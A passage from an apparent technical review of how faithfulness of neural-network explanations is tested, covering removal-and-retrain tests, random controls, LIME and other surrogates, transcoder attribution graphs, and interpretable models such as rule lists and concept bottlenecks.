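Suppose the two small networks were trained only on the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). Both would fit the training data perfectly and differ only at (1,0) and (0,1). The removal test would still be accurate about each network, but it would describe behaviour that no ordinary input produces. That description might be useful to a developer worried about strange inputs, but probably not to someone explaining an ordinary prediction. Zhu and colleagues consider it a poor guide to how a network handles the data it was made for.

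### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the highest-scoring features from every training and test input, trains a new network on the altered training inputs, and measures its accuracy on the altered test inputs. Retraining means the network is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on. The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution. By this test, many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

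Retraining the network on the damaged inputs means they are no longer unlike its training data, but *EvalAttAI* objects that the test then measures the accuracy of a new network. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have equal values and the original network uses only $x_1$. A correct attribution ranks $x_1$ first, so ROAR deletes it, and the new network learns to use $x_2$ instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct attribution fails the test.

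*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2026) traces part of the poor results that explanation methods get under ROAR to features with negative scores. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked features first, so these features stay in the image, and they often cover the object itself. A feature can support the right class and still get a negative score if it supports a rival class more. If two classes start with equal logits, and a feature adds 1 to the right class's logit and 3 to the other's, the probability of the right class falls from 50% to 12%. A retrained network can use such features to identify the right class.

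Their remedy is to keep the highest-scoring features, delete the rest and retrain, so that high accuracy is evidence for the attribution. They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets with 90% of the features removed. Under ROAR, all three did worse than random. In the versions that keep the top features, Integrated Gradients scored highest every time. Full retraining takes a lot of compute because it needs an attribution for every training image and a new training run for every method. The version that needs the least compute retrains only the network's final classification layer, on 10% of the data, and is about 100 times faster. It also leaves the original hidden layers unchanged, which partly answers the objection that retraining tests a new network.

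Cai and colleagues cite Integrated Gradients' win, which they think theory predicts, as evidence for their tests. That evidence is weak, because the tests were supposed to evaluate the methods. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage, since its baseline was the value that replaced deleted pixels. More reassuringly, the test also exposed a failure of Integrated Gradients. On the ImageNet photo collection, Cai and colleagues measured the area between the accuracy curves for deleting low-ranked features first and deleting high-ranked ones first. The area was 21.5 for a convolutional network but only 3.3 for a transformer, whose curves were hard to tell from random ones. Adding noise along the path from baseline to input raised the transformer's figure to 30.1.

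### Refilling the gaps

Another remedy leaves the network alone and repairs the input. Zhu and colleagues' method, FUD, uses a diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images. FUD fills the deleted region with noise and then changes the picture in many small steps, each of which makes it more like a real photograph, while holding the kept pixels fixed. Left to itself, a diffusion model might fill the gap where a dog's head used to be with another dog's head. So once the picture begins to look realistic, after about 5% of the steps, FUD also pushes it away from the class under test. Each step then follows

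$$\nabla \log P(\mathbf{x}_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid \mathbf{x}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the current picture and $y$ is the class. The diffusion model supplies the first term and the network under test supplies the second.

This deals with the black-cat problem and produces pictures closer to the training data, but it requires a good diffusion model for the kind of data being tested and many steps for each picture. Subtracting the gradient is meant to avoid adding evidence for the class, but it seems to go too far, because it favours pictures that the network scores as unlikely to belong to the class. A falling score could then reflect evidence against the class in the refilled region rather than the loss of the original pixels. Cai and colleagues object to generative refilling for a different reason, which is that an attribution is calculated relative to its own baseline, so a test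 that replaces features with anything else checks a different comparison.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applies a similar remedy to text. It uses a generator to rewrite the highlighted words while keeping the sentence fluent, then checks whether the language model's prediction changes.

In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) replace features with values from an adversarial copy of the input. They make the copy by adjusting the whole input over ten steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error, while keeping every value within a fixed distance of the original. They set that distance so that the full copy reduces accuracy to about chance. They then replace features in two orders, highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves.

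A random ranking should leave no area between the curves, so it can be used to check the test itself. Hsieh and colleagues did this for images, two representations of sound, and three representations of electrical brain recordings (EEG). With adversarial values, the average area was at most 0.003 in all six settings. Setting features to zero did equally well on images and sound but gave 0.126 for time windows of EEG, and filling them in from neighbouring values gave 0.088 for sound spectrograms. With either of these older replacements, the test therefore sometimes gives a positive score to an explanation that contains no information.

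Which method ranks best also depends on the replacement values. In all six settings, the best method with adversarial values was different from the best method with either of the other two replacements. On spectrograms, the plain gradient had an area of 0.657 when the gaps were filled from neighbouring values and 0.003, about the same as a random ranking, when they were filled with adversarial values. The network and the attribution scores were the same in both cases.

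Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two removal orders rank explanation methods alike. Their version, AIM, was the most consistent of the three in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature. Zeroing did particularly badly on ImageNet, where the two orders gave negatively correlated rankings for all three networks, but filling in from neighbours was more consistent than AIM there. Their image and sound tests used convolutional networks, so it is unclear how well AIM works on transformers. AIM also attacks a feature with an adversarial value instead of removing it, so the test measures where the network is easiest to fool, which may not be the features its original output depended on.

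### Random controls

A less demanding remedy still damages the input but compares the effect with that of removing the same amount of input elsewhere. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) removed past sales figures from a forecasting model's input in the order of their SHAP scores and also in random order. The forecast worsened significantly faster with the SHAP order on each of five random draws of SHAP's background data.

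*ICE*, by Basu and Chakraborty, turns the comparison into a statistical test for language models. It keeps the top 20% of words and computes the share of the original score that survives:

$$\frac{f(\mathbf{x}_R) - f(\varnothing)}{f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\varnothing)},$$

where $f(\varnothing)$ is the score for an empty text. In their illustration, a model gives a film review a 0.78 probability of being positive. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty text gives 0.50, so 79% of the score survives. ICE repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, and 50% is chance.

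Basu and Chakraborty either deleted the remaining words or replaced them with text from other examples, filtered to remove words that give away the answer. They tested seven language models on four English tasks, with attention weights and gradients as the explanations. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with swapped-in text, while in Qwen 2.5 the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. The median gap for attention on short texts was only 1.7 percentage points, so Llama's 44-point gap is an extreme case. It still shows that the choice of replacement can matter even with random controls, although swapped-in text can also introduce competing evidence that deletion does not.

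They describe explanations as worse than random in 18 of the 56 English combinations they tested with deletion, because the win rate was under 50%. Sixteen of those 18 rates are between 40% and 50%, so it would be fairer to call most of them no better than random. That is still a serious flaw in an explanation someone intends to use, and a raw sufficiency score would not have revealed it.

A control also has to remove a comparable amount of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that some tests for language models favour or penalise attribution methods according to how much of the text their scores happen to preserve. The paper corrects for the expected loss of information before comparing the methods.

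### Planted answers

These remedies improve the test, but none supplies a right answer to check it against. Basu and Chakraborty tried to calibrate ICE on clear cases, such as a gradient that highlights "a" and ignores "gorgeous", and both ways of replacing words gave that gradient's attribution a win rate of zero. But the case looks clear because people think "gorgeous" should matter more than "a", which is a judgement of plausibility. A better check is to make a change whose effect the tester knows in advance.

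Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions this way inside the small language model GPT-2. Their features were the units of a sparse autoencoder rather than words. The autoencoder rewrites GPT-2's hidden states as combinations of a few entries from a dictionary of 32,768. They trained a probe to read the sentiment of film reviews from these features and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then made 100 pairs of sentences that differed by one edit, such as deleting the only sentiment word or adding a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence.

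The test is only meaningful if the edits affect GPT-2. Its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions. The probability that SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above one whose activation had not was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, about the same as guessing. SHAP scores also correlated more strongly with the effect of ablating each feature after insertions (0.54) than after deletions (0.25).

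Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too slight to detect. The asymmetry may also come partly from the design, which compared ablation effects with scores for the edited sentence. A deleted word's features may no longer be active in that sentence, so ablating them would do nothing. The scores also apply to the probe, while the ablations measure effects in GPT-2, and the two may not rely on the same features. The study covers one old model, one layer and one task, so it doesn't support a general rule about deletions. But it adds to the evidence that agreement between methods is a poor check of faithfulness. With a nonlinear probe, three attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none reliably predicted which way a feature would push the output.

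Tests with known answers also have limits. The tester knows what was edited but not how the network uses the edited words, and results from simple edits may be weak evidence about complicated inputs. A tester knows the whole answer only for something like the two small networks.

### When the tests disagree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) applied 17 explanation methods to images and 3D data and scored them with 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness. For each method, it tested whether the faithfulness measures gave it more similar ranks than random rankings would. On images, they did in 44% of cases on average. They did in every case for Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, but in only a third of cases for Integrated Gradients itself.

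Some of this disagreement would remain even if no test damaged its inputs. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a four-feature example in which the output is 20 with all four present, and removing one lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness for each attribution's top two features.

| Attribution scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
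|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different set of scores does best on each measure. The scores 12, 3, 2, 1 perfectly predict the effect of removing any one feature, yet the two highest-scoring features add almost nothing to the output on their own. This happens even though the function is well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

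Shanklin and colleagues describe eight existing tests as combinations of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the network's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into a single number. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both compare predicted changes in the network's output with actual ones, but infidelity averages the squared errors while faithfulness correlation takes a correlation. Doubling every score in an explanation therefore doesn't change the correlation but can make the infidelity much worse. In their view, neither test is the true measure of faithfulness, because an explanation can only be accurate or inaccurate about a specific claim, and that claim has to be chosen to fit the explanation's purpose.

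### Credit-denial notices

One test case is the notice that an American lender sends to a rejected applicant. The official interpretation of the federal rule, Regulation B, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it does not prescribe any one method of choosing them. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted default risk among groups of features, and names the groups with the largest shares.

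The choice of reference profile depends partly on the purpose of the notice. The bank's researchers illustrated their method using a strong applicant as the reference, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. One of the regulation's examples similarly uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

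Knowing an explanation's purpose helps less when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But fixing either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either listed factor. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

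Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Improving only one of them would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. The two cases correspond to the "both" and "either" networks. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking method open, and a single ranked list may be too short to represent both cases fairly.

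A lender can use the purpose of an explanation to decide whether to look for factors that were needed or factors that were enough, but purpose doesn't determine whether a black, grey or refilled patch best represents a missing part of a photograph. Shanklin and colleagues concede that such choices may be partly a matter of measurement error. A company might also choose its purpose, and therefore its test, after seeing which test its explanations pass. Stating and defending the choice in advance would reduce that risk.

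### Behaviour and self-consistency

Basu and Chakraborty cite a more basic objection to these tests. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and reveal nothing about the process that produces them. Basu and Chakraborty accept this limitation but reply that testing behaviour is still the most practical option for models with billions of parameters.

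The objection is correct about what the tests observe. In the framework of Shanklin and colleagues, the only information a test may take from the network is its scores for the original and altered inputs. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a rejected applicant wants to know whether a different income would have changed the decision, a removal test that uses realistic incomes can answer that, because the question is about the network's behaviour. A researcher who reads a heat map as a record of the steps inside the network needs other evidence. Every test of this kind would give a given attribution the same marks on the recurrent network and the one-way chain that He and colleagues built, although the two compute differently.

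## Fitting a simpler model to stand in for the network

Unlike an attribution, which describes one output, a surrogate such as a short equation or a small decision tree also predicts what the network would do with other inputs. Any conclusions people draw from the surrogate are therefore only as reliable as its match to the network.

### LIME's linear model of one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME fits a small linear model around a single input and needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

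LIME first describes the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph, each marked 1 for present. It then makes thousands of altered copies by switching random selections of parts to 0, and runs the network on every copy. Finally it looks for the linear model $g$ that best predicts the network's outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily:

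$$\xi(\mathbf{x}) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{\mathbf{z}} \pi_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z})\,\big(f(\mathbf{z}) - g(\mathbf{z}')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z}) = e^{-D(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{z})^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is an altered copy, $\mathbf{z}'$ is its list of 1s and 0s, and $D$ is a distance. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the usual version it limits the model to at most $K$ parts, so the user sees at most $K$ words or patches, each with a weight. Finding the best $K$ parts would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

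One of the original examples was a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction consisted largely of words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These counts, which don't depend on LIME, suggest that the classifier did rely on "Posting".

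Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only local fidelity, meaning agreement with the classifier near the input. They also described two cases where the method can fail even locally. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason. If the network's output is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear model to find.

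### The neighbourhood decides the answer

The "both" and "either" networks show what a linear surrogate loses. With equal weight on all four inputs, least squares gives

$$g_{\text{both}} = -0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad g_{\text{either}} = 0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2.$$

Each equation explains two thirds of the variance in its network's scores. If any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, each equation also reproduces all four of its network's decisions, so its fidelity is perfect by that measure. But in the "both" network, switching on $x_1$ adds 1 to the output when $x_2$ is on and nothing when it is off, and the reverse is true in the "either" network. Both equations put the effect at 0.5 in every case, because a sum of separate terms cannot represent an interaction between the inputs. The equations differ only in the constant, which a bar chart of feature weights leaves out.

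LIME would weight the four inputs by how close they are to the one being explained. Suppose that input is (1,1), and that each feature switched off multiplies a copy's weight by $w$. (The formula above does this if the squared distance is the number of features changed, with $w = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$.) Each feature's weight in the fitted equation is then $1/(1+w)$ for the "both" network and $w/(1+w)$ for the "either" network.

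| $w$ | "both" network | "either" network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 (narrow neighbourhood) | 0.91 | 0.09 |

So a narrow neighbourhood does separate the networks, and the resulting attributions approach the effect of removing one feature. But the surrogate is less accurate further from the input being explained. With $w = 0.1$, the surrogate for the "both" network predicts −0.83 at (0,0), where the network outputs 0.

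*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) builds this dependence into its definition of fidelity. The measure is the average squared difference between surrogate and network over a stated distribution of inputs $\mu$,

$$D_\mu(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}\sim\mu}\big[(g(\mathbf{X}) - f(\mathbf{X}))^2\big],$$

and $\mu$ need not be the distribution used to fit the surrogate. The narrow surrogate for the "both" network has an error of 0.007 under its own weights and 0.174 when all four inputs count equally. The equally weighted surrogate manages 0.063 on that second test. Neither surrogate is better in general.

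LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same input can disagree. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured this on artificial data with eight features. Three features sorted the data into six regions, and within each region a particular set of three features decided the label. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, recording its top three features. The selection varied from run to run. In several regions, LIME mostly chose the features that separate the regions and missed the ones that mattered inside the region. Reducing the sampling width by a factor of ten at one of these points led LIME to select the features that mattered there. The comparison assumes that the forest learned the rule behind the data, which it may not have learned perfectly,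 but the effect of the sampling width is clear.

Taking more samples reduces the random variation but doesn't help with choosing the width. Developers can also build models that mislead sampling-based explainers, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020.

### Trees and rules for the whole network

Other surrogates cover the network's entire range of inputs. Barez and colleagues point to examples from the early 1990s, when researchers extracted finite automata (machines that step between a fixed number of states) from recurrent networks. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, traces the practice of scoring surrogates by their agreement with the original network to papers from 1995. Researchers usually collect inputs, replace their true labels with the network's outputs, train a decision tree or a list of rules on the result, and measure the surrogate's agreement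 with the network on inputs held back from training.

The main choice is how complex to make the simpler model. A decision tree with two splits reproduces the "both" network exactly by checking whether $x_1$ is on and, if so, whether $x_2$ is on. Unlike the linear equation, this tree shows the interaction. A tree with one split can explain only a third of the variance, and it does equally well with either feature. An arbitrary tie-break or a slight imbalance in the sample then determines whether the network appears to depend on $x_1$ alone or on $x_2$ alone. Real networks need far larger trees for a close match, and a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to read than the network.

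A high agreement rate can also be easy to achieve when the network makes the same decision in most cases. If a network refuses 5% of loan applications, a surrogate that approves every application agrees with it 95% of the time but explains none of the refusals. Calculating fidelity separately for each class, as some of the studies in *Unifying VXAI* do, exposes this failure.

A surrogate may closely match a network's outputs and still miss what makes the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. Some matched the network's outputs closely but lost most of its advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted the data worse than a linear model trained on it directly. If a network beats a linear model by capturing an interaction between inputs, a linear surrogate leaves that interaction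 out.

A surrogate can stand in for a system that nobody outside the company can examine. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, used demographic information. They had its scores for real defendants but not the model, so they trained a random forest to imitate the scores and then ran LIME on the forest. For two high-risk defendants, LIME consistently selected race and age among the top features. Zhang and colleagues called the explanations trustworthy because they were consistent, and concluded that COMPAS probably uses demographic features too. But LIME fits its own surrogate to the forest, which is already a surrogate for COMPAS, and consistency only shows that LIME's explanations of the forest are stable. The forest could be using race as a substitute for information that COMPAS has and the public dataset lacks.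 The result is a reason to investigate COMPAS, as Zhang and colleagues presented it, but weak evidence about how COMPAS works.

### Agreement on familiar inputs

Researchers usually measure a surrogate's fidelity on inputs like those used to fit it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, also tested surrogates on inputs unlike those. They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The models did this perfectly when nesting patterns from the training data were filled with different bracket types, almost perfectly on new patterns, and with about 75% accuracy on deeper nesting.

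The researchers then simplified the attention head in the second layer. A head selects which earlier position to read by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. When the team reduced these lists to the four dimensions along which they varied most, nearly 100% of the model's predictions on familiar patterns stayed the same. On new patterns, the original model still did almost perfectly, but the simplified one often gave different answers. It seemed to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost the finer distinctions that harder strings require.

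The first simplified model would lead someone to underestimate how well the network copes with new inputs, but a simplified model can also lead them to overestimate it. Another simplification, which forced the head to read only its highest-scoring position, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

The same thing happened, less uniformly, in models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one head that helps copy names from earlier in a program left 75% of the relevant predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in programming languages the model had never seen. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. Close agreement on familiar inputs therefore can't be assumed to carry over to unfamiliar ones. These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, so the experiments don't show how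 large the gap would be in a modern language model.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines the newer practice of studying an open language model as a substitute for a closed commercial one. Two models could make the same predictions, or have similar internal mechanisms, and still differ in their attributions. The paper recommends checking a substitute at the level the researcher wants to interpret, so matching answers are not enough for a researcher who wants to know which words mattered to the closed model.

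### Imitating the inside

A surrogate that copies only outputs is free to reach them in any way it likes. One response is to make it copy the network's intermediate values as well. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at the AI company Anthropic. Language models of the usual design alternate attention heads with blocks of ordinary neurons called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes an MLP hard to read. The team trained a substitute for the MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder:

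$$\mathbf{u}^{(l)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)}\mathbf{a}^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k\to l)}\,\mathbf{u}^{(k)}.$$

At layer $l$, the transcoder takes the hidden state $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ entering the MLP and turns it into feature activations $\mathbf{u}^{(l)}$. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. The estimate $\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(l)}$ of the MLP's output is the sum of contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one. Training penalises errors in the estimates and the number of active features, so only a hundred or so features out of millions are active on a given token. Many features respond to something a person can name.

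Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention heads. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its replacement, on prompts written for that study. The two figures come from different models and prompts, so comparing them gives little evidence about which transcoder is better. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a replacement for all 32 MLPs of an image generator kept the composition and style of its pictures but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges.

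A surrogate that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. They add an error term at every layer, equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but this match is not evidence of faithfulness, because the error terms would close the gap however bad the transcoder was. Even if the transcoder always produced zero, the error terms would supply the MLP's entire output. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanisms.

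The analysis produces an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Each connection is weighted by how much one node contributed to the next. A useful check is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. In one example this was 61%, compared with 37% when the team used a separate transcoder for each layer. Researchers then prune the graph to make it readable, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

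Some predictions from these graphs have held up in the original model. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the right approximate size. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning would suggest 92. Across the graphs, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Making the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

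Other graphs left out important parts of the computation. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose 1945, but the graph showed little more than the model copying the letter of the correct option. Identifying that option depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. For a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the prompt being unlike the transcoder's usual data. Friedman and colleagues found the same weakness, but here the error terms make it visible.

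### Why the graph is not a program

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains why an attribution graph is not the algorithm the network follows, although it looks like a flow chart. A person could run a complete explanation on an input to get the network's output. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate an output from the graph without the original network.

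The small networks show the difference on the input (1,1), if we treat each network's ReLU unit as a feature. In the "both" network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each contribute 1 to the unit, the bias contributes −1, and the output is 1. Those contributions don't show what happens at (0,0), where the bias alone would give −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0. In the "either" network, the two inputs bring the unit's sum below zero, which switches it off. A graph of active features would therefore contain only the constant 1 and neither input, although the output is 1 because the inputs switched the unit off. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where recognising a familiar name suppresses features that represent being unable to answer. Their graphs omit such features unless a researcher already suspects them and adds them by hand.

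Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that copying intermediate values is enough to recover a network's structure. A transcoder has many more units than the MLP it replaces, of a different type, and can represent computations that the MLP could not. To illustrate the danger, they imagine splitting a network's weights into one component per training example, each built to give the network's exact output on that example. The result would amount to a giant lookup table. Their own method splits the weights into pieces that add up to the originals, and requires that removing any combination of the pieces not needed for an input leaves the output unchanged. This keeps the explanation within the network's own architecture. But their diagrams for a language model with 67 million parameters are still attribution graphs, and they describe their account of its behaviour as incomplete.

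### Surrogates as idealised models

Critics of post-hoc explanation object to surrogates in principle. They regard a surrogate's explanations as rationalisations because it computes something different from the network and sometimes disagrees with it. One of these critics, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, would rather build readable models from the start. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that good scientific models also differ from what they describe. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and never attracted one another. The law helps students understand real gases even though no gas fits that description.

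Fleisher argues that LIME misrepresents networks in the same helpful ways. It is simple enough to understand, and it focuses on the small changes that a rejected loan applicant could make. It also gives some features a weight of zero, which indicates that they made no important difference, just as the gas law indicates that attraction between molecules can usually be ignored.

This is a good answer to the claim that surrogates can never give understanding. But the gas law works as an idealisation because physicists know what it leaves out and when the omission matters. They can predict that it will fail at high pressure and use the van der Waals equation to add the missing terms. A LIME user rarely knows this much about the surrogate. A zero weight may mean that a feature made no difference, or only that the list of $K$ features was already full. The user also doesn't know in advance where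 the linear model stops working. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare at present, and proposes judging surrogates by the standards applied to any scientific model, such as accuracy and predictive power.

By those standards, a single fidelity score is not enough. The linear equations for the "both" and "either" networks have the same score, since each explains two thirds of the variance. But when one feature is present, the first predicts an output 0.25 too high and the second an output 0.25 too low. Someone who knows about these errors can use either equation as a summary and correct it when necessary, but the score alone doesn't show which way to correct it.

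## Building a network whose explanation is part of its computation

A surrogate can disagree with the network it describes because the two are separate models. Some researchers avoid this problem by building models people can read directly, or networks whose outputs come from quantities people can name.

### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for using models people can read, rather than explaining ones they can't, in high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment. Rudin argued that an explanation that matched a model everywhere could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and people who can't tell which cases those are can't trust it in any of them.

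But an explanation can be wrong about some things and still be right about the matter in question. The claim that switching off $x_1$ at (1,1) changes the "both" network's output from 1 to 0 is exactly true, although it doesn't cover other inputs. The argument is stronger against surrogates, which make a prediction for every input, but a user can still run the surrogate and the network on a particular input to see whether they agree.

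Rudin's second objection still applies after that check, because two models can make the same predictions while using different features. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the data, so a rule that uses race could match the predictions fairly well and still misdescribe the model. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

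Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per defendant. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by searching for the rules $f$ that minimise

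$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies example } i] + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f).$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is justified only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took under a minute on this dataset, but problems of this kind are computationally hard in general.

### Concept bottlenecks

Rules like these work when the inputs already mean something to people. Pixels don't, so a concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first converts an image into named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes the design as two functions:

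$$\mathbf{x} \xrightarrow{\;g\;} \hat{\mathbf{c}} \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \hat{\mathbf{y}}.$$

The concept encoder $g$ scores each concept, such as "black wings", usually with a number between 0 and 1. The label predictor $f$ turns those scores into an answer, such as a species of bird. Training requires correct labels for both the concepts and the answers, and penalises errors in each.

If $f$ is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction. Users can also correct the concepts. A radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept to 1, and the predictor will use the corrected value. If accuracy rises as experts supply more correct concepts, that is evidence that the predictor uses them well. But the encoder is still an ordinary network, so the model can explain why black wings suggested a certain species without explaining why it scored the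 wings as black.

### What concept names leave out

Suppose a model has to tell zebras from tigers, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "striped". The correct concept label is 1 for every picture, so predictions based on that label alone can't be more than 50% accurate. But the encoder can learn to score zebras 0.90 and tigers 0.99 for "striped", and the predictor can learn to answer "tiger" for any score above 0.95. The model then identifies every animal correctly and is right that each one is striped, but the fact that an animal is striped doesn't explain why the model chose one answer over the other.

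Researchers call this leakage. A concept leaks information about the answer if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

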